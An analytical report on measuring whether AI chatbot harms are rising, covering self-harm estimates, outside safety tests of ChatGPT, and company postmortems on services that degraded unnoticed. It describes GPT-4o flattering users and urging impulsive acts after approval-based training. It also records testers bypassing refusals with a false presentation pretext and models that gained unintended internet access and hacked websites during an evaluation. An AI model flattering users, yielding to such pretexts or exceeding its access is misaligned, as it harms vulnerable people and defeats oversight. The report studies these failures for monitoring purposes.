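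Raw incident counts are a poor substitute for harm rates. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's database of AI incidents and found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm. After they removed duplicates and general articles, the remaining entries described one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025. Most of the apparent rise came from news coverage.

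A harm rate can mislead when its denominator is chosen for convenience. For investment scams that use deepfakes, the relevant exposure is the number of scam attempts, which nobody counts. The easiest substitute is the number of American adults online, about 249 million, which has barely changed since 2023. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, so complaints per adult online rose by about half while this measure of exposure stayed flat. But Mengesha and colleagues think scam attempts probably grew at least as fast as the losses, and they leave the case unclassified.

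### Flat exposure in the probabilistic version

The grid treats each trend as certain. To allow for uncertainty, the analyst can give each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor u, meaning that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. A computer draws many possible values of exposure (E₁, E₂) and harm (H₁, H₂) and calculates for each draw

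exposure trend = ln(E₂/E₁)

harm-rate trend = ln(H₂/H₁) − ln(E₂/E₁)

Any draw in which either trend lies between −0.05 and 0.05 goes to Unclassifiable. A further step limits the total weight that the four named classes can share to c_E × c_H, where

c_E = |P(exposure trend > 0.05) − P(exposure trend < −0.05)|

and c_H is the same quantity for the harm rate. Each is close to 1 when the direction of the trend is clear and 0 when a rise and a fall are equally likely.

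The invented operator's misses doubled from 300 to 600 while its traffic stayed at 10 million conversations a week. It knows its traffic exactly, so the exposure trend is zero in every draw and all the weight goes to Unclassifiable. If it had only uncertain estimates of its traffic, and they were equal for the two periods, exposure would be as likely to have risen as fallen, so c_E would be zero and the named classes would still get no weight. The result would be the same if misses had risen to 30,000. Even if the operator estimated that exposure had risen by 10%, with an uncertainty factor of 1.5 for each period, c_E would be only 0.25, and at least three quarters of the weight would remain on Unclassifiable.

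When the analyst removes all uncertainty and sets the flat band to zero, the probabilistic version reproduces the grid except when exposure is exactly flat. Mengesha and colleagues state that the match is exact, but a trend of zero still falls within a band of zero width, so the case remains Unclassifiable, while the grid puts it under Escalating.

This defect is in the labelling, not the underlying calculation, which also produces a 95% interval for the harm-rate trend. If the operator knows each week's misses to within a factor of 1.2, the interval for the rate ratio is 1.5 to 2.6, which is clear evidence of a rise.

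### The self-harm estimate

The framework's main worked example uses the estimate above of US conversations about suicide and self-harm. Exposure tripled to 12 million conversations and harmful conversations rose by two thirds to 4 million, so the harm rate fell to about 0.56 of its former level. (The paper prints the division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is nearly right.) With an uncertainty factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the weights are 58.6% for Mitigating, 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating.

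Mengesha and colleagues estimate exposure from ChatGPT's weekly users, scaling the number up to include all chatbots and down to include only the United States. This gives about 34 million people in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then assume that 0.15% of these people have a suicidal conversation each week, the share that OpenAI published in October 2025. Because they hold this share constant for two years, estimated exposure rises only because the number of users does, and it would not reflect any change in how common suicidal conversations were among users.

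The harm estimate is the number of these conversations multiplied by the share of bad replies, which is assumed to be 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The exposure estimate affects the harm rate only by setting each month's weight, so the fall from 0.60 to 0.33 comes almost entirely from the assumed shares. The probabilistic version draws harm and exposure independently, as if they came from separate evidence.

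Annual totals also obscure the rise and fall in harm that the assumptions imply for 2025. In January 2024, 34 million users would have had about 31,000 harmful conversations a week. If the number of users grew steadily through 2025, the weekly number of harmful conversations would have reached about 150,000 in July. By December it would have dropped to about 29,000, slightly below the January 2024 level, despite seven times as many users. The class for the whole year, with harm up by two thirds, describes neither the months before August nor the months after it. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a reversal within a period.

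### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

The assumed shares of bad replies come from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, chosen because they were likely to produce bad replies. A 60% failure rate on these tests almost certainly overstates the rate in ordinary conversations about suicide. The trend could still be right if the failure rate in live conversations had fallen by the same proportion as the test failure rate. OpenAI's figures allow a partial check because they compare the August 2025 GPT-5 model with an updated version, which went live on 3 October according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

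| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Compliant replies on difficult tests, August version | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Compliant replies on difficult tests, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in non-compliant replies on those tests | 89% | 61% | 94% |
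| Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in live traffic | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

A reply is "compliant" if it fully meets OpenAI's written guidelines. The falls on the difficult tests can be calculated from the two rows above them. For suicide and self-harm, the improvement on the tests is close to the improvement in live traffic, but for the other two topics the tests overstate the improvement in live traffic.

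The comparison with GPT-4o, the default model before August 2025, casts more doubt on the self-harm estimate. Mengesha and colleagues assume that bad replies fell from 60% with GPT-4o to 8% with the October version, a drop of 87%. Clinicians found a drop of only 52%, which would take the rate from 60% to 29%. If the whole drop came at the end of September, the harm rate for 2025 would be about 0.49 instead of 0.33, or 81% of the 2024 level instead of 56%. The case would still be rated Mitigating, but with much less confidence.

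Keeping the figure at 60% until October may make the August version look better than it was. If the October version gave 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o and 65% fewer than the August version, the August version gave 0.48 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.4 times as many as GPT-4o. The same calculation gives a ratio of 1.7 for psychosis and mania and 2.9 for emotional reliance. These ratios are only weak evidence of a worsening in August, because clinicians made one comparison and the other came from OpenAI's own measurements of different conversations. OpenAI also used the same guidelines to train the October version and to track its performance, so its measurements may have shown more improvement than clinicians would have found.

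None of these figures form a series that could reveal a worsening. The prevalence figures cover a single date, and the compliance figures cover two versions of one model. For live traffic, OpenAI published the percentage fall in bad replies but not the rate itself, so outsiders can't calculate how many bad replies there were. The judged rates that Williams and colleagues published for four ChatGPT releases are closer to a series, but they span less than a year and vary a good deal within each release. Anthropic's published refusal rate measures wrongful blocks, so it could stay flat while misses rose.

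Each of OpenAI's difficult test sets contains more than 1,000 conversations. With 1,000 cases, a fall in compliance from 91% to 88% between two releases would be 2.2 standard errors, enough to justify a closer look. Outsiders could notice a decline of that size on these cases if OpenAI reran the same sets on every release and published the results. If the guidelines or the grader changed, OpenAI would also need to rescore the old replies to keep the results comparable.

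### The Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests

An outside test of the August version seemed to confirm the possible worsening in OpenAI's figures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs to both GPT-4o and GPT-5. Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that researchers judged 52 of GPT-4o's replies (43%) and 63 of GPT-5's (53%) harmful.

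If the two sets of replies were independent, the difference of 9.2 percentage points would have a standard error of 6.4 points. The two-sided p-value would be 0.16, and the 95% interval would run from 3 points better to 22 points worse. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size would require about 460 independent replies from each model.

However, both models received the same prompts, so a paired test, which uses only the prompts on which the models differed, is more appropriate. GPT-5 gave 11 more harmful replies than GPT-4o, but many different splits could produce that difference. If GPT-5 gave a harmful reply on 11 prompts where GPT-4o didn't, and never the reverse, the p-value is 0.001. If the split was 18 to 7, it is 0.04, and if it was 30 to 19, it is 0.15. The evidence for a worsening therefore depends on how many prompts GPT-5 handled better than GPT-4o, which can't be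 worked out from the totals. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) says that GPT-5 produced "significantly more" harmful responses, but the totals alone don't show that the difference is statistically significant.

An earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is another reason for caution. *Fake Friend* (2025), published in August, describes 60 prompts that researchers sent to GPT-4o 20 times each. They labelled 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) harmful. GPT-5 had the same rate in October, so comparing those two results would suggest that nothing had changed. GPT-4o's own rate in October was 43%, which means its two results differ by as much as the October results for GPT-4o and GPT-5. Different prompts, a different version of GPT-4o or stricter labelling could each explain the gap between GPT-4o's results.

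The 1,200 replies contain much less information than 1,200 independent replies would, because repeating a prompt mostly repeated its result. Of the 60 prompts, 24 never produced a harmful reply, and the other 36 did so 89% of the time. If the harm rate is generalised to other prompts on the same topics, its standard error is at least 5.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for independent replies. Testing more prompts with fewer repetitions would have been a better use of the effort.

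The two models differed most clearly in how they ended their replies. Quinn, in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, reports that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue in 99% of cases and GPT-4o in 9%. Chance cannot explain a gap that large. But in the August test, GPT-4o suggested a follow-up in 297 of its 638 harmful replies, and those alone are about 25% of all 1,200 replies. Either the model or the definition must have changed since then. An offer to continue can lead a vulnerable person further into a dangerous subject, but it is not harmful in itself, and a test of single replies does not measure where it leads.

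CCDH blames the change in harmful replies on OpenAI's new safety training. GPT-4o usually either answered or refused. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that GPT-5 instead learned to be as helpful as possible within safety limits, because the same question can come from someone planning a firework display or someone building a bomb. When CCDH asked for a fictional suicide note addressed to parents, GPT-4o refused and GPT-5 wrote one, which CCDH counted as harmful. A developer that judges replies by how dangerous their content is in practice could count some such notes as safe. Testing more prompts would not resolve this disagreement about what counts as harm. If reviewers graded the severity of each reply without knowing which model wrote it, their scores would show whether GPT-5 had become more dangerous or only less likely to refuse.

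According to Landymore, OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect the improvements of early October, and that CCDH had used the API, the interface for software developers, instead of ChatGPT itself, which has additional protections. The timing objection is fair if the question is how safe ChatGPT was when the study appeared, but it does not address whether the August version was worse than GPT-4o while people were using it.

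Results from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) give mixed evidence on the API. In the August study, its researchers also put the 60 prompts to GPT-4o through ordinary ChatGPT accounts and got 45 harmful replies. Through the API, only 36 of the prompts produced a harmful reply at least once in 20 attempts. ChatGPT therefore looked less safe than the API, although the researchers using ChatGPT sometimes got around refusals by claiming that a request was for a presentation. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes two ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5 in September 2025, from an account registered to a 13-year-old. These also produced harmful replies, but two conversations are too few to estimate a rate. The researchers reported the 20 worst replies to OpenAI, which answered one report within two weeks.

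Testing ChatGPT and OpenAI's API with the same attacks would show how much protection ChatGPT adds. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) uses this design to measure the gap between each company's API and its consumer product for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, in English and French.

### ChatGPT before and after its teen version

In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a mode with stronger protections for users under 18. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, had tested ChatGPT in July and early August. According to its report *ChatGPT for Teens*, its testers repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after 18 August. This kept exposure constant, as it is when an operator sends its own fixed test requests.

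The testers wrote 390 prompts about mental health, and three child psychiatrists decided that 201 of them needed a crisis response. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* gives the share of replies to those 201 prompts that pointed to each kind of help. The p-values below are calculated as if the two rounds were independent samples of 201 replies each.

| Reply pointed to | Before the launch | After the launch | Two-sided p-value |
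|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | 0.03 |
| A medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% | 0.04 |
| A trusted adult | 87% | 94% | 0.02 |

This is stronger evidence of a change than the CCDH totals, though none of the three p-values clearly falls below the 1.7% threshold that a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons requires. A paired analysis might well give smaller p-values. It is less clear whether the change was for the worse. Teenagers in danger may need a hotline they can call at once, but some may be helped more by a parent who takes them to a doctor. Reviewers found much of the crisis advice clinically sound, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*. The shares describe what the replies contained, and no teenager took part in the test.

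The cause is also uncertain, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model during the same weeks, which would affect adults' accounts too. Running the same prompts on adult accounts at both times would separate the effect of the teen mode from that of a general change in ChatGPT.

Common Sense Media also linked about a dozen new teen accounts to parents' accounts and used them to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. Engadget reports that no parent received an alert, while the Los Angeles Times mentions "only a handful". If there were no alerts from 12 accounts, the 95% upper limit on the chance of an alert would be 22%, which would still be poor for a feature meant to warn parents about these conversations.

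OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls became active, which can take a few hours after a parent links an account. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that the testers had confirmed with OpenAI beforehand that the teen features were fully launched, and that they stand by their findings. Both statements can be true, because a fully launched feature can still be inactive on an account linked an hour earlier. Repeating the test on accounts linked several days earlier would settle the dispute.

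The objection applies to the alerts but not to the change in crisis advice, which does not depend on a linked parent. In the fuller statement quoted by Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), OpenAI likewise limits its point about timing to parental notifications: if its account of the timing is right, the tests do not establish whether the notifications work as designed. OpenAI also disputes more generally that the tests reflect how the safeguards work in practice.

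On the day the assessment appeared, OpenAI published figures on how teenagers use ChatGPT. Nearly 1.2 million used its interactive learning visuals in one week, and fewer than 2% of teen users spent more than three hours on it without a break. Both figures measure exposure, so neither shows whether ChatGPT's answers to teenagers in crisis have changed.

Common Sense Media's successive ratings of ChatGPT do not form a usable series either. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* says the organization had earlier rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall and "Unacceptable Risk" for mental health support. The 2026 rating for the teen version is "Unacceptable Risk" overall. The product changed between the ratings, so the worse overall rating could reflect a new feature that failed rather than a higher rate of harmful replies.

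Tests that use single prompts can also miss deterioration within a conversation. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that chatbots' safeguards weakened greatly in long conversations resembling those that teenagers have. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations, based on cases it had selected as likely to fail. The two tests used different conversations and standards, so it's unclear whether their results conflict. If teenagers' conversations became longer, harm could rise while a test of single prompts gave the same result every month.

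The testers have an interest in the results. CCDH campaigns for regulation of AI companies, and Common Sense Media sponsored a Californian law on chatbots and children that takes effect in July 2027. The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that ran Common Sense Media's tests, and OpenAI checked a draft for factual accuracy but had no say over the findings. Publishing prompts and replies protects against bias better than a tester's neutrality does, because anyone can relabel the replies. CCDH printed its 60 prompts in full, so another group could rerun them on each new model.

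### Legal duties to monitor

Regulation does not yet supply the missing series. Mengesha and colleagues write that Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. Measure 3.5 of the accompanying code of practice does the same for the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. Both require providers to collect and analyse relevant data, but neither prescribes a method of analysis. If that reading is right, two providers could comply while one tracked the traffic it blocked and the other audited the traffic it let through, and their results would not be comparable.

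The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, but the reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. Mengesha and colleagues add that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms most people would consider serious. Laws in California and New York cover only a few leading developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a system. They also don't require reports to be made public. A gradual rise in harmful replies to teenagers would probably not trigger a report under either state's law.

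## Case reports of AI services that worsened without an alarm

Companies publish few continuous figures on harm, but they sometimes explain afterwards how a service got worse without setting off an alarm. These accounts contain details that outsiders can't get elsewhere, such as which tests the company ran and how its staff interpreted the results. But the company decides what to leave out, and none of the four accounts below gives harm rates from before and after the change.

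### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company says such behaviour can raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

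The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training makes highly rewarded replies more likely, and users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model while OpenAI tracked measures such as ratings, preferences and patterns of use. But thumbs ratings were also part of the training reward, so the A/B test was not an independent check. A model trained to win approval tends to do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its replies are good for people.

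Averages can also hide harm to a few users. Suppose an update raises the share of positive ratings from 80% to 82% in 99% of conversations, and lowers it from 80% to 40% in the 1% where flattery does damage. The overall share still rises to 81.6%. A real A/B test might show even less of the harm, because users may rate bad advice highly when it flatters them.

Some expert testers said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company launched the model anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it. It then monitored early use and feedback, and the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, three days after the rollout began. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

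OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good. In its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The testers' doubts show that a warning existed before the launch, but not how reliable such warnings are. OpenAI counts only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, and does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. A sycophancy test would probably have caught the problem too, but OpenAI's account does not compare the old and new versions on such a test.

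### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's other admission of 2025 concerns a weakness with no known starting date. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged on 26 August that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages. OpenAI added that its classifiers had sometimes failed to block content because they underestimated its severity.

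An operator that counts only conversations will not notice if they become longer, as in the earlier example of a mix shift. Length matters even if the safeguard does not weaken. If every reply in a risky conversation has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 10 replies has a 1% chance of at least one harmful reply, and a conversation with 200 has an 18% chance. Counting replies instead of conversations would account for this, but OpenAI's admission implies that the chance per reply also rises as a conversation goes on, so a count of replies would still understate the danger of long conversations.

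OpenAI's statement reports that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, but it does not name a metric that stayed normal while safeguards failed. The improvement and the safeguard failures can both be real if most of the conversations behind that figure were short. The improvement is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's October figures, which imply that the August version of GPT-5 gave about 1.4 times as many undesired replies about suicide and self-harm as GPT-4o. OpenAI probably measured different conversations or applied different standards, which makes the apparent worsening in August even more doubtful.

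It is also unclear who noticed the weakness in long conversations, or when. OpenAI writes that it learned of the weakness "over time", and that recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises led it to publish sooner than planned. Its statement is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but OpenAI does not report that conversations became longer or that harm increased.

OpenAI said it was adjusting its classifiers' thresholds and strengthening its safeguards for long conversations. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it announced that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models and introduce parental controls within a month. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the model update that the company described in October.

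Later, OpenAI began to give the model short summaries of safety-relevant context to help with risks that emerge gradually. In the company's own tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries improved safe-response performance by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI has also described new evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health.

A tester could look for this weakness by making the same hazardous request after 1, 20 and 200 messages and comparing the miss rates. Common Sense Media found weakened safeguards through long test conversations later in 2025. It's unclear whether such a test would have alerted OpenAI any earlier, because the company doesn't say when it first knew.

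### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains in unusual detail why the company took weeks to diagnose this partial failure. It covers answer quality rather than safety and reports no rise in harmful replies.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Anthropic's response |
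|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Change reversed on 2 September |
| Compiler error | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Change reversed for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September |

The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long texts. The output fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code. The compiler error could remove the most probable next word from consideration. An older workaround had hidden this error from December 2024 until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

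Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and trials on small groups of users. Its evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

At first, the routing fault affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If the model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 30% of those sent to the wrong server, the fault would lower its overall score from 80% to 79.6%. Because test scores are noisy, Anthropic would have needed about 125,000 questions in each of two runs to have an 80% chance of detecting so small a drop with a one-sided 5% test. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests, and about 350 questions per run would have been enough. These figures apply only if test questions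 take the same route as customers' requests, because a test sent straight to the correct servers would not reveal the fault.

Users noticed first, in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply, but staff did not immediately connect the increase with that change.

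The complaints were confusing because each fault produced different symptoms, on different platforms and at different rates. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Privacy rules made diagnosis harder by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

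Overlapping faults also make it harder to confirm a diagnosis by reversing one change and checking whether complaints stop, because the remaining faults keep producing them. By 9 September, Anthropic had declared two faults resolved in a status notice that Willison (2025) quotes. Three days later, *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the affected models. Anthropic finished correcting the routing fault on its own platform on 16 September, six weeks after it began.

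Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and plans to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such a test would very probably have caught the output fault sooner, since software can easily detect Thai text in an English answer.

Breaking down user ratings by server group might have exposed the routing fault. If the share of negative ratings doubled from 1% to 2% among the 0.8% of requests that were misrouted, the overall share would rise only to 1.008%, but comparing server groups would show the full doubling. This is conjecture, as Anthropic does not report trying it on the August data.

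### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

The best-documented case from 2026 is the earlier example of Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers, which did not run on its platforms for contractors. The case shows that a company can lack a safeguard without noticing, but it does not show that anyone was harmed. The safeguard had never worked on this traffic, so it did not get worse. But if contractors used each new model when it was released, missing a request could have become more dangerous over those months because the models were becoming more capable.

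According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms. Their 133 million exchanges amount to roughly 400,000 a day. A block count would not have revealed the problem, because these exchanges produced no log entries and the block rate on other traffic could have stayed steady. Anthropic's formal risk report of February 2026 also missed the problem because it did not consider the contractor platforms. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

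The gap lasted until April 2026, and The Next Web does not say who found it. After reviewing the old conversations, Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Anthropic's disclosure corrected its February assessment and was partly meant to prompt other developers to check for similar gaps. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) agrees with the company that the main concern is the likelihood of similar mistakes that nobody has found yet.

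An operator can find such a gap by comparing the number of exchanges the models served with the number the classifier logged. Here those counts would have been about 400,000 a day and zero. Sending a known hazardous request from a contractor's account would also have shown that the classifier did not respond. Nobody reports having tried either check at the time, but both results would follow from how the fault worked, so these inferences are firmer than the conjectures about the other cases.

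### A survey of silent incidents

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) tries to count such failures. The title refers to a system that is failing while every measure in use looks as it would if the system were working. Bajaj calls the blindness incidental if the available data could reveal the failure but nobody has set up the right monitor, and structural if no measure based on those data could reveal it. By these definitions, the contractor gap was incidental, because Anthropic could have counted the exchanges it served.

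The paper covers 50 incidents. Bajaj took 36 from public sources, including court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company postmortems and the technology press, and constructed the other 14 from anonymised patterns of failure in businesses. The paper does not describe a systematic search for incidents. Although it describes them as failures of large language models, its sources include the inquiry into Horizon, an accounting system that the UK Post Office began using in 1999.

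Bajaj classifies 19 of the 36 public incidents (53%) as silent. In this count, "silent" means that no monitoring alert went off and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. One example is a change in GPT-4's behaviour in March 2023, which developers reported on forums about a week after it began. An incident can be silent without any rise in the harm rate, so the 53% is not the share of worsening services that escaped detection.

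| Type of failure | Public incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 8 |
| Integration with other software | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0 |
| Model drift | 4 | 2 |

All five evaluation failures are silent by definition, because Bajaj's category covers cases where the measuring system itself failed. Without them, 14 of 31 incidents (45%) are silent. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample of all failures, the 95% interval around 53% would run from 37% to 68%. The 14 constructed incidents, half of which are silent, add no support because Bajaj chose their contents.

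The coding is also inconsistent. Elsewhere in the paper, "silent" means that discovery took weeks to months, and "delayed" means hours to days. But the median time to discovery for the 13 safety incidents was 72 hours, so people must have found at least two of the eight silent ones within three days. Bajaj also codes an American court case over invented legal citations as "delayed", despite writing in the introduction that no alert went off. OpenAI's sycophantic update would be "silent" if the test is whether an automatic alert went off, but "delayed" if it is how long discovery took.

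Only Bajaj labelled the full set of incidents. A second engineer, whose work the paper cites, independently labelled 20 of them and agreed with Bajaj on every one. But they compared only the type of failure, so their agreement doesn't show how reliably two people would apply the label "silent".

### Selection bias in case reports

A failure becomes a case report only if people notice it and make it public, so silent failures can make up a very different share of published cases than of all failures. Suppose silent failures are one tenth as likely to become public as other failures, because most go undiscovered. Bajaj's 19 silent and 17 other incidents would then imply that about 92% of all failures are silent. If instead the other failures are one tenth as likely to become public as silent ones, because companies quietly fix whatever sets off an alert, the share would be about 10%. We can't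 tell from the published cases which assumption is closer to the truth.

Bajaj acknowledges that public sources favour severe incidents, but argues that the 53% is not a result of this bias because, as one would expect, none of the four infrastructure failures was silent. Four cases are weak support for the labels, and they do not show that published failures resemble unpublished ones.

Published detection delays have a similar bias. The median delay for Bajaj's 36 public incidents is 72 hours, but this excludes failures that nobody has found yet. It probably also excludes many failures that companies fixed within minutes, so the true median could be longer or shorter.

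The number of known failures also depends on how hard people look. Thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records. Such a review could lead to a burst of published incidents even if failures had become no more common.

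Reporting laws, such as those in California and New York, can reduce the bias from companies' reluctance to publish. But LawAI, which analyses AI law, finds it far from clear whether even the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, triggered a duty to report under such laws. A reporting duty also cannot cover failures that a service's operator has not noticed.

The four cases above are an even more selective group, since each was included because ordinary checks missed something. One such case is enough to show that good evaluations and satisfied users don't guarantee a safe update, but we can't tell from these cases how often such checks fail.

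An operator could estimate how often its updates make the service worse without being noticed by drawing a random sample of past updates, including those that caused no complaints, and testing the versions before and after each one for harms it did not measure at the time. If it examined 60 updates and found no hidden worsening, it could say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of its updates caused a worsening that these tests can detect.
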